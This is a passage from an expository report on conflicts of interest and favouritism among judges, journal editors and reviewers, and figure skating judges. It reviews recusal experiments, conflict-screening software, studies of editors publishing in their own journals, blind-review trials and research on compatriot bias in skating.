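| Donor-lawyer left the case | 9.7% | 11.7% | 0% | 5.9% |

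The letter had no detectable effect on recusal. After adjustment for differences between the cases, the estimated increase in Wisconsin was 1.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3. The experiment was so small that it could have missed a true increase of 10 points, so it rules out only a large effect.

Another 210 Wisconsin cases met the criteria but did not enter the experiment, mostly because of limits on using the same judge twice. Judges stepped aside in 12 of these and in 2 of the 32 control cases, or just under 6 percent of the two groups combined. The donation was the reason even less often, since the judge in one of the two control cases left because of a close relationship with the parties.

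Disclosure changed much more. In the 242 Wisconsin cases without a letter, Thorley found no record of a judge mentioning the donation. After a letter, judges disclosed the donation in 8 of 28 cases, by discussing it with the parties, mentioning it in a recusal document or placing the letter in the court file. The difference is far too large to be chance. Some judges may have mentioned donations in hearings without this being recorded in the files, but there is no reason to expect that to have happened less often in the cases with letters.

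No opposing lawyer asked the judge to step aside in any of the 60 experimental cases, including the eight with a disclosure. Eight cases are too few to show that disclosure never prompts a challenge, but lawyers have reasons to avoid one. The judge who decides the request will also decide the case if the request fails, and the lawyer may soon appear before that judge again. Some donor-lawyers in the study had more than 20 cases before the same judge in two years. Texas lawyers have a saying that anyone who points a recusal motion at a judge should load it with a silver bullet. A lawyer who has donated to other judges may also not want to establish that donations are disqualifying.

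The Harris County results are less reliable because judges in the control group may have heard about the requests from other judges. In October 2016, a court official wrote to the researchers on behalf of the judges, some of whom had reported their letters. The researchers stopped the Texas part of the study early.

An unsolicited letter from strangers is not a formal motion, and judges may have thrown some of the letters away. The donations were small compared with the $3 million in *Caperton*, and many judges could reasonably have believed that $300 would not influence them. The experiment didn't measure whether it did, but it does show that judges who are free to stay on a case nearly always stay, even after someone has told them how the case looks from outside. Thorley (2023), in *The Failure of Judicial Recusal and Disclosure Rules*, concluded that requiring more disclosure would probably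 help little.

### What conflict software can catch

Computers can help most with the stock ban, since it requires no judgment about appearances. Federal courts have used automated screening for well over a decade. Each judge keeps a list of companies, people and law firms that should trigger a recusal, and software compares that list with the names in every new case. If a name matches, the judge or a staff member reviews it.

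The Supreme Court had no software for recusal checks until 2026. That January, Justice Samuel Alito withdrew less than a week before argument from a case about whether oil companies could be held liable for damage to the Louisiana coast. He owned stock in a company that had indicated it would not take part in the Supreme Court case but was still a party to the lawsuit in the lower court (Howe, *Supreme Court updates recusals process*). The Court announced its new software a month later, though the justices had asked officials to look into the idea in 2023 (Guillén, 2026, *Supreme Court steps up recusal checks after Alito near-miss*).

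The software compares the parties and lawyers in each case with a list from each justice's chambers. Rule changes that took effect in March 2026 improve the information about the parties. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Revisions to Rules of the Supreme Court of the United States* (2026), the side that brings a case must list every party in the lower-court case, with the stock ticker symbol of each company that has one. The opposing side must name any party missing from that list. Corporations must also name their parent companies and any publicly held company that owns at least 10 percent of their stock.

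A program may fail to match "Exxon Mobil Corp." with "ExxonMobil" by name, but it can match them by their ticker symbol, XOM. Because the list covers the parties in the lower court, it should also include a company that has dropped out of the appeal, like the one in the Louisiana case.

Conflict-screening software still depends on judges to supply an accurate list of their holdings. Federal appeals judges already had computerized screening when the Center for Public Integrity reviewed three years of their disclosure forms and found more violations. FindLaw reports 24 conflicts over stock and 2 over ties to a law firm, among 255 judges. It attributes the system's weakness to the judges, who must report their holdings, keep the list current and review the matches. If an adviser buys shares for a judge and nobody updates the list, the software will miss any conflict those shares create.

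Even a perfect list of a judge's investments, checked against the parties in a case, misses stakes in other companies that the ruling could affect. In September 2026, one week before argument, Alito withdrew from *Suncor Energy v. Boulder County*, in which a Colorado county was suing Suncor and ExxonMobil over climate change. He owned no stock in either company, so software that compared his holdings with the parties would have found no match. But ABC News' *Alito steps aside in a major climate case after scrutiny* (2026) reports that he held shares in ConocoPhillips and Phillips 66, which could have benefited from a ruling that protected the industry from dozens of similar lawsuits.

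Alito said afterwards that the Court's legal office had told him he didn't have to withdraw, but that he thought it "prudent" after studying the arguments. He had already taken part in February, when the justices agreed to hear the companies' appeal (Reason, *Justice Alito Says Recusal in Suncor Energy v. Boulder County*, 2026). He had also resisted months of calls to withdraw, and *Alito’s Recusal From Climate Case* (Lavelle, 2026) raises the possibility that his earlier participation decided whether the Court took the case. Only four votes are needed to accept a case, and the justices don't normally publish how they voted.

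Friendships, ambitions, past public positions and campaign support given through an independent group are even harder to match against a list. Large donors are likely to give through such groups.

### Arbitrators, and what disclosure does to people

International arbitration relies less on the judgment of the person being challenged. Its main reference is the International Bar Association's Guidelines on Conflicts of Interest in International Arbitration, revised in 2024. Arbitrators and the institutions that oversee them widely use the guidelines, though the guidelines aren't law. The general test is whether a reasonable third person who knew the facts would have justifiable doubts about the arbitrator's impartiality.

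The guidelines sort typical situations into coloured lists. Part of the Red List covers conflicts that the parties cannot waive, such as an arbitrator's significant financial interest in a party. The Orange List contains ties that an arbitrator should disclose, such as two or more appointments by the same party within three years. A party that does not object within 30 days of learning about such a tie has accepted it. Under the 2024 version, parties count as knowing whatever they could have found with a reasonable search. Trivial ties, such as membership of the same professional association, are on the Green List and need no disclosure.

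If a party objects to an arbitrator, someone else usually decides whether the arbitrator must step aside. At the International Chamber of Commerce, the decision is made by its court, a supervisory body that does not rule on the dispute itself. At ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between investors and states, the other two arbitrators on the tribunal decide, and the chair of the centre's governing council takes over if they disagree. ICSID's approach is only a partial improvement on letting the arbitrator decide, because the other two may have to go on working with the colleague they are judging.

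Few challenges succeed even when an outside body decides them. The London Court of International Arbitration reported that between 2010 and 2017 parties brought challenges in fewer than 2 percent of its cases, and about a fifth of those succeeded. A low rate could mean that most challenges are weak, that the people deciding them are lenient, or that arbitrators with serious conflicts resign or decline the appointment before anyone needs to rule. The figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

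This system depends heavily on disclosure, which can lead the person disclosing a conflict to give more biased advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers guessed the value of the coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance, with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, others if it was high. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when their incentive was secret and about $24 when the guessers knew about it. The guessers discounted the advice after the disclosure, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

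Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount the advice, or they may feel free to give biased advice to someone who has been warned. Only the second applies easily to judges, because a losing party can't discount a ruling the way a listener discounts advice. A judge who has disclosed a tie and heard no objection might feel entitled to stop worrying about it.

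Later experiments found that disclosure can help in some conditions. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. When advisers knew they would have to disclose it, more of them turned down the conflicting incentive and gave better advice. In work published in 2019, Sah also found that disclosure reduced bias when it reminded advisers of a professional duty to put clients first. The coin-jar advisers had no such duty and could not avoid the conflict.

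Judges have a strong professional norm of impartiality, and a judge who owns shares can sell them, so the later results may fit courts better than the coin-jar experiment does. But a judge who discloses a campaign donation can't undo it, and nobody in these experiments was a sitting judge. The Wisconsin cases come closest to a test in court, but they show only that disclosure didn't lead to challenges, not whether it changed rulings.

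### What stepping aside costs

Recusal causes little disruption when another judge can take over a new case, but nobody can replace a recused Supreme Court justice. If the remaining eight justices split evenly, the lower court's ruling stands and sets no national precedent. Several justices have spoken of a "duty to sit" for this reason. However, research cited in *Deciding Not to Decide* found that recusals produced a tie less than 6 percent of the time when one was possible, perhaps because justices avoid recusing themselves from cases that look close.

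In trial courts, the main drawback of recusal is the loss of the judge's knowledge of the case. If a judge steps aside after a year, both sides must pay their lawyers to explain the evidence and the history of the dispute again to a new judge. This is a good reason to check for conflicts at the beginning, as the software does, but it hardly justifies keeping a judge who failed to do so.

A strict recusal rule also changes which judges hear which cases. At the time of the experiment, 26 Wisconsin counties had only one circuit judge, so a recusal there meant bringing in a judge from elsewhere. A ban on hearing donors' cases would mostly affect judges who had to raise money for a contested election. The replacements might be less biased on average, but they would also differ in experience and outlook from the judges they replace.

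Donors adapt to strict rules as well. In 1995, Alabama passed a law requiring judges to step aside if a party or lawyer had given more than $4,000 to their campaign. The state never enforced it, but *The Effect of Per Se Recusal Rules on Donor Behavior* (Miller and Curry, 2013) found that large donations to state supreme court candidates became less likely. *Recusal as Remedy* (Edelstein and Benesh, 2024) suggests that strict recusal rules may discourage donors who hope to influence a judge, because the judge would have to leave their cases. If the Alabama law did cause the drop, a recusal rule can prevent some stakes from arising, which is better than removing judges afterwards. But Alabama's lawyers also sent more of their money through political action committees, presumably because the law didn't cover them, so some of the stakes probably survived in a form that was harder to trace.

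Under automatic recusal, a lawyer who dislikes a judge could donate just enough to disqualify that judge from the lawyer's future cases, a tactic Thorley calls "pay-not-to-play". Parties can also misuse the vaguer standard by challenging a judge whose views they dislike, in the hope of drawing a more favourable one. Van Orsdol (2023), in *Reining in Recusals*, argues that litigants have turned recusal into a weapon, and proposes changes to when and how strictly appeals courts review these decisions. In the Deepwater Horizon litigation, Halliburton and Transocean asked Judge Barbier to leave the case. They were probably not worried about his bonds, since having lent them money would, if anything, have given him reason to favour them.

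Thorley proposes that court staff, not the judge, automatically tell both sides about donations, and that each side then be able to reject a judge without giving a reason. The opposing lawyer would not have to accuse the judge of bias, and the judge would not have to rule on the accusation. Thorley accepts that parties will be strategic. Some would use their rejection to avoid a strict judge who has no conflict, but if each side had only one rejection, they could not keep rejecting judges until they found one they liked.

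## Do an editor's ties bring bias, knowledge or both?

Academic journals often struggle to find an expert with no ties to an author, so strict recusal would be harder for them than for most courts. An editor decides which papers to publish, usually after asking a few specialists, called reviewers or referees, for advice. In a small field, the editor may work in the author's department, have supervised the author's doctorate, or have spent years arguing against the author's theory. Many editors also submit their own papers to the journals they edit.

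These ties give an editor reasons to favour some papers and resist others, but they also bring information. An editor who has heard a colleague present a project three times knows more about it than a stranger does. Editors also benefit when the papers they publish are widely cited, because a widely cited journal raises its editors' standing. This discourages favouritism to some extent, since a friend's weak paper will probably attract few citations.

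The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) have long told editors to withdraw from decisions where they have a conflict of interest. Another editor then chooses the reviewers and makes the decision. This helps only if the second editor is independent of the author. *A survey of biomedical journals to detect editorial bias and nepotistic behavior* (Scanff, Naudet and colleagues, 2021) describes the journal *New Microbes and New Infections*, where the researcher Didier Raoult had co-authored 32 percent of the 728 papers. The editor-in-chief and six associate editors worked for him, so passing one of his papers from one of these editors to another would have changed little.

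### Editors who publish in their own journals

Scanff and colleagues looked for similar patterns in 5,468 biomedical journals, which published almost 5 million articles between 2015 and 2019. In the median journal, the most prolific author had written 2.9 percent of the articles. In the most concentrated 5 percent of journals, that author had written at least 10.6 percent. The researchers then randomly sampled 100 journals in which a few authors dominated, and found full editorial board lists for 98. In 60 of the 98, the most prolific author sat on the board, and in 25 that person was the editor-in-chief.

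A high count can have an innocent cause. The highest in the survey, 767 articles, was for a journalist at *The BMJ*. After removing cases in which several authors shared a name, Scanff and colleagues (*Correction*, 2022) found that the most research articles by one academic in one journal was 198. That academic was also on the journal's board.

The time journals took to accept papers is more suspicious. Among the half of journals that reported the dates, the typical wait was 85 days for the most prolific authors and 107 days for everyone else. In about 10 percent of these journals, the median wait for the most prolific author's papers was less than three weeks, which leaves little time for serious review, compared with only 2 percent of journals for other authors' papers. Experienced authors may need fewer revisions, but that seems unlikely to explain acceptance within three weeks.

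In *Gender inequality and self-publication are common among academic editors*, Liu, Holme and colleagues (2023) followed 12,995 editors from many disciplines at Elsevier, the largest academic publisher, for up to five years after their appointment. The study excluded editorials, which editors write as part of the job.

| Share of own papers published in own journal | Editors | Editors-in-chief |
| --- | --- | --- |
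| At least one-tenth | 24% | 32% |
| At least one-fifth | 12% | 19% |
| At least one-third | 6% | 11% |

Liu and colleagues also matched editors with similar scientists who had published in the same journal at about the same rate before the editors were appointed. Afterwards, the editors with high rates published there far more than their matches. They also published there more than the average member of their own board, so a custom of board members contributing papers doesn't fully explain the difference. But some of them worked in fields with few other journals, and others may have sent good work to a young journal to build its reputation. Publication counts can't show whether the papers deserved to be published.

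### Using citations to detect favouritism

Economists have tried to answer that question by using citations as a measure of a paper's quality. Papers by an editor's friends should be cited less on average than others in the same journal if the editor accepts them too easily, and more if the editor uses those ties to find good work.

*Favoritism versus Search for Good Papers* (Laband and Piette, 1994) found evidence of both bias and knowledge. Editors occasionally published poor papers by colleagues and former students, but on balance their connections helped them attract papers that became highly cited. However, editors tend to come from strong departments, whose members might write highly cited papers no matter who the editor was.

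In *Networks and productivity*, Brogaard, Engelberg and Parsons (2014) followed more than 50,000 articles in 30 economics and finance journals as editors came and went. A 2012 draft by Brogaard and colleagues explains the method using the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), which had an editor at the *American Economic Review* from 1981 to 1986. The researchers compared how much UCLA published in that journal during those years with how much it published there in other years and in journals where it had no editor. Across all the journals, a university published about twice as many papers in a journal while one of its professors was editor. The increase began and ended abruptly with the editor's term, and in finance it did not extend to similar journals, so general improvement in the department is an unlikely cause.

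Papers by an editor's colleagues or past co-authors averaged about 52 citations, compared with 31 for other papers. Differences between individual authors explained most of that gap. When Brogaard and colleagues adjusted for those differences, the connected papers still received about 9 percent more citations. They concluded that editors use their knowledge to pick better papers.

Their explanation also covers the increase in the number of papers. Suppose a safe paper will earn 30 citations, while a risky one has a 20 percent chance of earning 100 and will otherwise earn none. The risky paper is worth 20 citations on average, so an editor without more information should choose the safe one. But suppose the editor knows the author and can tell good risky papers from bad ones 80 percent of the time. A risky paper that this editor thinks is good has a 50 percent chance of success, so it is worth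 50 citations on average. The informed editor therefore publishes more papers by colleagues, and those papers receive more citations.

### What citations can't show

Average citations can hide favouritism. Suppose an editor accepts strangers' papers only if they are expected to earn at least 30 citations, and the accepted ones average 40. Colleagues submit ten papers that will earn 60 citations each and five that will earn 20, and the editor accepts all fifteen. The colleagues' papers average about 47 citations, more than the strangers', even though the editor lowered the standard for five of them. Comparing papers by the same author reduces this problem, but Brogaard et al. did this only for the 500 most prolific authors. In the five leading general economics journals, this adjustment removed almost all of the citation advantage of colleagues' papers.

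Citations measure attention as well as quality, and an editor can influence attention. Connected papers were more likely to appear first in an issue, and papers in that position received about 50 percent more citations. This may be because editors put the best papers first. Appearing in the same issue as a future "star" paper also raised a paper's citations, by about 8 percent, but Brogaard and colleagues found that editors did not steer connected papers into those issues. This is only mildly reassuring, because an editor who wanted to help a friend would do more by putting the friend's paper first.

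Other research points towards favouritism. Inside Higher Ed reported on a study that found bias towards an academic in-group at some journals, though its authors acknowledged that editors might be using an author's background as a sign of quality. Citation studies also leave out any stranger's paper that a journal rejected to make room for a colleague's. The rejected paper might have been better, even if the colleague's was good.

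### Who benefits from a seat on the board?

In *Network Effects or Rent Extraction?*, Ductor and Visser (2022) asked who had written the extra papers. They used a broader sample of 106 economics and finance journals from 1990 to 2011 and included all board members, from advisers to editors who make final decisions. The figures below are the average number of papers a department published in one journal each year.

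| Authors of the papers | Nobody from the department on the board | Increase when somebody was |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Board member alone | 0.023 | +0.023 |
| Board member with people from other departments | 0.075 | +0.054 |
| Board member with departmental colleagues | 0.038 | +0.039 |
| Other members of the department | 0.394 | +0.043 |
| All papers | 0.529 | +0.159 |

(The "board member" rows also count papers that these people wrote before or after their time on the board.)

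Board members wrote or co-wrote 73 percent of the extra papers. When Ductor and Visser looked only at 28 of the 30 journals in the earlier study, board members accounted for essentially all of the increase. That is hard to reconcile with the draft in which Brogaard and colleagues wrote that removing editors' own papers changed virtually nothing. The studies cover different years and count different roles, which may explain part of the disagreement. Ductor and Visser's claim is easier to trust because they published the full breakdown, while Brogaard and colleagues gave the matter one sentence.

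Papers that board members wrote alone received about 24 percent fewer citations if they appeared while the author was on the journal's board, which also suggests favoritism. The difference remained when editorials and short articles were left out. Citations to the department's other papers showed no clear change, so Ductor and Visser found no sign that board members lowered the standard for colleagues or discovered good papers that others would have missed. That finding is less secure, because under a different statistical model, citations fell for all types of paper when the person joined as an editor with final say.

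Ductor and Visser therefore suggest that journals stop considering papers by their own board members. Some researchers would then refuse to serve on boards, but the rule would be easy to check, and journals would no longer need to find an independent editor within the same small group. The rule would be harder to justify in a field with only one or two suitable journals.

### Hiding the authors' names

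Journals can't ban every paper by someone an editor or reviewer knows, but they can hide the authors' names. In single-blind review, reviewers see the authors' names but stay anonymous themselves. In double-blind review, neither group sees the other's names.

In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) randomly divided a computer science conference's reviewers into two groups and showed the authors' names to only one. Most of the 500 papers received two reviews from each group. The researchers used the blind reviewers' scores to estimate each paper's quality, then tested whether the other reviewers favoured certain authors beyond what that estimate predicted.

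When reviewers saw the authors' names, the odds of a favourable review rose by a factor of 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for papers with an author at a top university and 2.10 for papers with an author at a top technology company. A paper with a 25 percent chance of a favourable review would see that chance rise to about 35 percent with a famous author or one at a top university, and to about 41 percent with one at a top technology company.

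Part of this may not be bias. Two blind reviewers of the same paper often disagreed (their scores correlated at only 0.38), so their average is a rough measure of quality. If famous authors' papers were better in ways that these reviewers missed, the method would count the difference as favouritism. Reviewers also had some choice of papers, and those who saw the names preferred papers from top institutions.

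A later experiment avoided the quality problem by using a single paper. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) had a finance journal send reviewers a paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute. The reviewers had all accepted an invitation that named no author. Some then saw only Smith's name on the manuscript, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw neither.

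| Name on the manuscript | Reviews | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |

A reviewer could reasonably expect a Nobel laureate's paper to be good before reading it. But Smith's name also raised the reviewers' ratings of the figures and tables, which they could see for themselves. Admiration for the author apparently changed how they judged the work itself.

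The harm to Inoua would probably be smaller in practice. Huber and colleagues sent other reviewers an invitation that already named him, and those who agreed to review the paper judged it less harshly. With this effect included, the difference between naming him and hiding his name was no longer statistically significant, but Smith's advantage remained. The experiment used only one paper and one very famous author.

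Both experiments measured the effect of an author's status, not of a reviewer's stake in the outcome. Few of the reviewers would have known Smith personally, and he could not reward them for a kind review because he would not learn who they were. Hiding names should also reduce favouritism towards friends, since reviewers can favour a friend only if they recognise the work, but neither experiment tested that. The closest evidence is that reviewers at the conference did not clearly favour authors from their own country when they could see the names, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

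Other studies of blinding have had less striking results. In the late 1980s, the economist Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* to single-blind or double-blind review. Tomkins and colleagues summarise her results as showing that authors at middle-ranking institutions did better when reviewers saw their names, while there was no significant difference for those at the top and bottom. According to *Editorial favoritism in economics?*, double-blind review also lowered acceptance rates.

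Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) describes a study in which double-blind review reduced the advantage of prestigious authors less than the researchers had hoped, and reviewers disagreed with one another more. Reviewers may previously have agreed partly because they all deferred to the same famous names, in which case little of value was lost when they agreed less.

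### Who can still tell?

Blinding works only if reviewers can't identify the authors. Tomkins and colleagues cite research in which a computer program identified who wrote anonymous papers 40 to 50 percent of the time, and 80 percent of the time for authors with at least 100 earlier publications. Human reviewers may do better or worse than the program, but blinding probably works least well for well-known authors, who gain the most from having their names seen. Many researchers also post drafts online before submitting them. Huber and colleagues kept their paper off the internet until their experiment was over, which few authors would do. The American Economic Association announced in 2011 that it would abandon double-blind review, partly because anonymity was hard to maintain.

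Its other reason was that blinding deprived reviewers of useful information, such as what they needed to assess an author's conflicts of interest. A reviewer who doesn't know who the author is also can't disclose a friendship with them. At the conference, 47 of 121 reviewers who couldn't see authors' names declared a conflict, compared with 59 of 121 who could. Tomkins and colleagues found that this difference was not statistically significant. The conference software also detected some conflicts by matching email addresses. A journal can also have staff who know the names check for conflicts before sending a paper to reviewers.

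In double-blind review, the editor can usually still see the authors' names. The editor also chooses the reviewers, decides how much weight to give their advice, and can reject a paper without sending it to them, which is called a desk rejection. In *Clubs and Networks in Economics*, Carrell, Figlio and Lusher studied submissions to the *Journal of Human Resources*, including rejected ones, and found that ties to authors had a large influence on both editors' decisions and reviewers' recommendations. Ductor and Visser report from that study that the desk rejection rate was 4.6 percentage points lower for authors who had ever been an editor's colleague than for other authors, when the average rate was 37 percent.

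That comparison still doesn't separate favouritism from knowledge, because an editor may have good reason to think a former colleague's paper deserves a full review. To separate them, a journal could first hide authors' names until the editor had decided which papers to send to reviewers. If the advantage disappeared, the journal could then ask independent reviewers to judge the papers that editors had treated differently. Registered reports, in which a journal commits to a study before the results exist, limit the editor's later discretion but don't hide the author.

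### Reviewers who compete with authors

Reviewers can also have a stake in rejecting a paper, most obviously when they compete with its author for a prize or a place in a journal. In a laboratory experiment, 144 participants created art and reviewed one another's work for exhibition, under stronger or weaker competition. The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair* describes this "Art Exhibition Game" as a simplified version of scientific publishing.

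*Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) found that competition produced more innovative and varied art, but also more unfair reviews and less agreement between reviewers. Times Higher Education reported that participants marked down rivals to improve their own chances. More work was rejected, but the exhibited work was no better. Because the experimenters controlled how strongly people competed, this is more direct evidence about the effect of having a stake than the studies of famous names. Real reviewers may be more restrained if an editor knows who they are and can stop using them, or less restrained if rejecting a paper protects years of their own work.

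Hiding names does little to counter this kind of self-interest. Many conferences accept a limited number of papers, so a reviewer who has also submitted one gains slightly from every rejection, no matter whose paper it is. A conference could weaken that incentive by dividing submissions into groups with separate quotas and having authors review only papers from another group. A harsh review would then not free a place for the reviewer's own paper.

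## Do publicity, monitoring and panel scoring make sports judging fairer?

Skating judges can see who is on the ice, so the sport cannot hide competitors' identities the way journals can hide an author's name from a reviewer. After two vote-trading scandals, figure skating made the judges anonymous instead. The public could still read every mark but could no longer tell which judge had given it.

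Zitzewitz (2012), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, describes two figure skating scandals. At the 1998 Winter Olympics, a judge taped a Ukrainian colleague, Yuri Balkov, saying how he planned to rank the skaters. At the 2002 Games, five judges allegedly agreed in advance to put a Russian pair first, and the pair won although most observers preferred a Canadian pair. The French judge, Marie-Reine Le Gougne, said her national federation had pressed her to vote for the Russians in exchange for a vote for a French couple in ice dance. She later took this back. Newsday (2026) reports that an investigation found her guilty of misconduct and the Canadians also received gold medals.

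Five votes were enough because a majority of the judges decided each placing at the time. A skater ranked first by five of nine judges would win even if the other four ranked them last.

### Hiding the judges

From the 2002–03 season, the International Skating Union (ISU), which governs figure skating, stopped disclosing which judge gave which mark. It argued that people who trade votes need to check that they got what they were promised. Suppose the French judge agrees to back the Russian pair. If marks are published with judges' names, the Russians can see whether she did. If the marks are anonymous, she can accept the deal, mark honestly and claim to have kept her word, so her promise is worth less to them. Secret ballots protect voters from bribes and threats in the same way.

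But anonymity does nothing to discourage a judge who favours a compatriot without any deal, because that judge has no partner to deceive. It also stops journalists, rival teams and statisticians from checking individual judges. The American skating federation objected for this reason and continued to publish each judge's marks at its own national competitions. Even with anonymity, a federation that had bought five votes and saw only four high marks would know that somebody had broken the deal, though not who.

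The ISU also began dropping some judges' marks at random, typically three out of twelve, so that colluding judges could not be sure their marks would count. This made the results less reliable. At the 2006 World Championships, the silver and bronze medallists in pairs would have swapped places if every judge's marks had counted. The ISU later began listing the marks in a shuffled order, which made it harder for outsiders to calculate how dropping marks had affected the results.

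Zitzewitz tested whether anonymity worked by measuring the compatriot-judge effect, the extra score an athlete receives when a judge from the same country sits on the panel. Anonymity hid which mark came from the compatriot, so he compared each skater's scores on panels with and without a compatriot judge. He adjusted for how generous the judging was in each round and for whether the skater was competing at home.

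The sport replaced its scoring scale soon after it introduced anonymity, so the table covers three periods. The last column shows the effect divided by the standard deviation of scores within a round, which makes effects on the two scales comparable.

| Seasons | Scoring scale | Judges' marks | Events | Effect in points (standard error) | Effect relative to spread of scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
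| 2000–2002 | Old | Named | 16 | 0.053 (0.043) | 4.3% |
| 2002–2004 | Old | Anonymous | 23 | 0.064 (0.035) | 5.2% |
| 2003–2009 | New | Anonymous | 107 | 0.612 (0.215) | 5.1% |

The effect rose by about 20 percent when the marks became anonymous. Panels also grew from about eight judges to eleven on average, which should have diluted the influence of any one judge, so Zitzewitz concluded that anonymity had failed. But the rise is tiny compared with the standard errors, and the figures are compatible with the effect having tripled or disappeared. They don't support the ISU's hope that secrecy would reduce favouritism, but they are only weak evidence that secrecy increased it.

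Zitzewitz also found signs that vote trading continued. Under the new scale, skaters with a compatriot on their own panel gained about 0.39 points on the subjective parts of the score. They gained another 0.09 if a compatriot sat on the panel of another discipline at the same event, even though that judge never marked them. This pattern fits the alleged 2002 deal to trade a vote in pairs for one in ice dance.

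### Colleagues who trade and colleagues who resist

In an earlier study, from 2006, Zitzewitz used named marks to separate the compatriot's contribution from that of the other judges. In skating, between 70 and 75 percent of the benefit came from the others. The compatriot is the most generous judge, but the others' smaller contributions can add up to more. Suppose the compatriot adds 0.3 to a skater's mark and each of seven colleagues adds 0.1. The colleagues contribute 0.7 of the total 1.0. Someone who compared the compatriot only with the rest of the panel would estimate the favouritism at 0.2 and miss the 0.1 that each colleague added.

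Ski jumping judges also favoured their compatriots, but the other four judges marked a jumper slightly lower when a compatriot was on the panel, which cancelled the advantage (Zitzewitz, 2014, *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*). In skating, by contrast, Zitzewitz estimated that a compatriot judge was worth about two places at the 2002 Olympics (Science News, *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity*).

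He attributes part of the difference to who chose the Olympic judges. In ski jumping, the international federation chose them and tended to pick the least biased, whereas in skating the national federations tended to pick the most biased. A ski jumping judge who wanted to work at the Olympics therefore had a reason to look fair at smaller competitions, while a skating judge had a reason to look loyal. Consistent with this explanation, ski jumping judges showed less favouritism at minor events than at major ones, and skating judges showed more.

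Two sports are too few to show that the method of selecting judges caused the difference, since skating and ski jumping differ in many other ways. Comparing one sport before and after it changed who selects its judges would give better evidence. After 2002, people discussed having the ISU choose skating judges, but the national federations apparently kept that power.

Later research also casts doubt on both halves of the contrast. In *Nationalistic bias among international experts*, Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2022) studied ski jumping from 2010 to 2017 and again found that judges favoured their compatriots, but found no sign that the other judges adjusted their marks to compensate. Either ski jumping judges had stopped offsetting one another's bias by then, or the earlier result was partly chance.

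The evidence of vote trading in skating has a different weakness. Skaters could score higher when a compatriot is on the panel even if every judge is honest, because a federation may send a judge when it expects its skaters to do well, and improving skaters may earn their federation a place on more panels. When Liu and Shen (2026), in *Taste or Strategy?*, accounted for each skater's past results and choreographer in a similar comparison of recent seasons, the apparent generosity of the other judges shrank substantially. Zitzewitz had tried to rule out better skating as the explanation by checking the points that skaters receive for the difficulty of their programmes. These did not rise when a compatriot was on the panel, but the check would miss a skater who performed the same jumps better.

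### Naming the judges again

In 2014, the Russian skater Adelina Sotnikova beat the defending champion, Kim Yuna of South Korea, at the Olympics in Sochi, and fans petitioned the ISU to investigate. At the ISU's congress later that year, the United States, Greece and Russia proposed ending judges' anonymity. A majority voted for the proposal, but it failed, according to Around the Rings' *ISU upholds election changes*. The ISU abolished anonymity two years later, according to Eurosport's *Despite reforms, figure skating battles scoring flaws*.

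Publishing marks with judges' names led statisticians to study skating judges again. Dumoulin and Mercier, in *Accuracy and National Bias of Figure Skating Judges*, developed methods for monitoring individual judges, and Liu and Shen collected every mark from 172 competitions over the ten seasons that followed. Zitzewitz had complained about how long it took to extract scores from web pages and PDF files, and urged the ISU to publish them as a ready-made dataset. Liu and Shen's project began as a classroom demonstration of using AI to collect data.

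A comparison of judges who had marked the same performance, adjusted for how generous each judge usually was, found that judges scored compatriots higher than the rest of the panel did. The average gap was 1.73 percent of roughly the best score in that discipline and season. It was largest in ice dance, which has no jumps, and for the parts of a performance that depend most on the judge's taste.

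This favouritism has declined, from an average of 2.43 percent in the first two seasons with named marks to 1.92 percent in the next two and 1.44 percent from 2021 to 2026. The first drop followed the 2018 Olympics, after which the ISU suspended two Chinese judges for national bias and required its reviewers to report suspected bias at every competition. The second came when the ISU told the reviewers to compare a judge's total for each skater with that judge's totals for the skaters who had placed just above and below, and around the same time it suspended another judge for a year.

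The timing suggests that reviews and suspensions did more than publication alone, since favouritism was highest when marks were already public but reviews were looser. But the ISU also changed the marking scale in 2018, which may explain part of the first drop. There is no equivalent figure for the last anonymous seasons, so the effect of restoring the names is unknown. The ISU had always known who gave which mark, and it promised thorough internal monitoring when it introduced anonymity, but Zitzewitz's results suggest that this monitoring achieved little without outsiders watching.

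### Bias that follows the standings

A judge may honestly prefer the style of skating taught in their own country, or may know a compatriot's ability better from watching domestic competitions. Liu and Shen looked for behaviour that neither of these could explain.

In competitions where skaters performed in a random order, judges gave compatriots who skated early a larger bonus than those who skated late. Taste and familiarity can't explain this difference, because they don't depend on a random draw. A judge who wants a compatriot to win has a reason to favor early skaters more, because the judge can't yet tell how large a bonus the compatriot will need. Near the end, the judge can see whether a bonus would change the placings and give no more than necessary. Liu and Shen calculated that at least a fifth of the average bonus must come from something other than taste or familiarity.

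Judges also marked down their compatriots' close rivals, whom Liu and Shen defined as skaters within three places of the compatriot in the running order. In the second half of a competition, when the leaders skate last, a judge marked a rival about 0.26 percent lower if the compatriot had already skated and was still in contention. There was no such penalty if the compatriot had fallen out of contention, whereas a judge who disliked foreign styles would have marked the rival down in both cases.

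Each judge with a compatriot to protect penalizes other skaters only slightly, but a panel can include several such judges. With three or four, their combined penalty is 36 to 48 percent of the bonus a skater typically gets from one compatriot judge.

### The 2026 ice dance title

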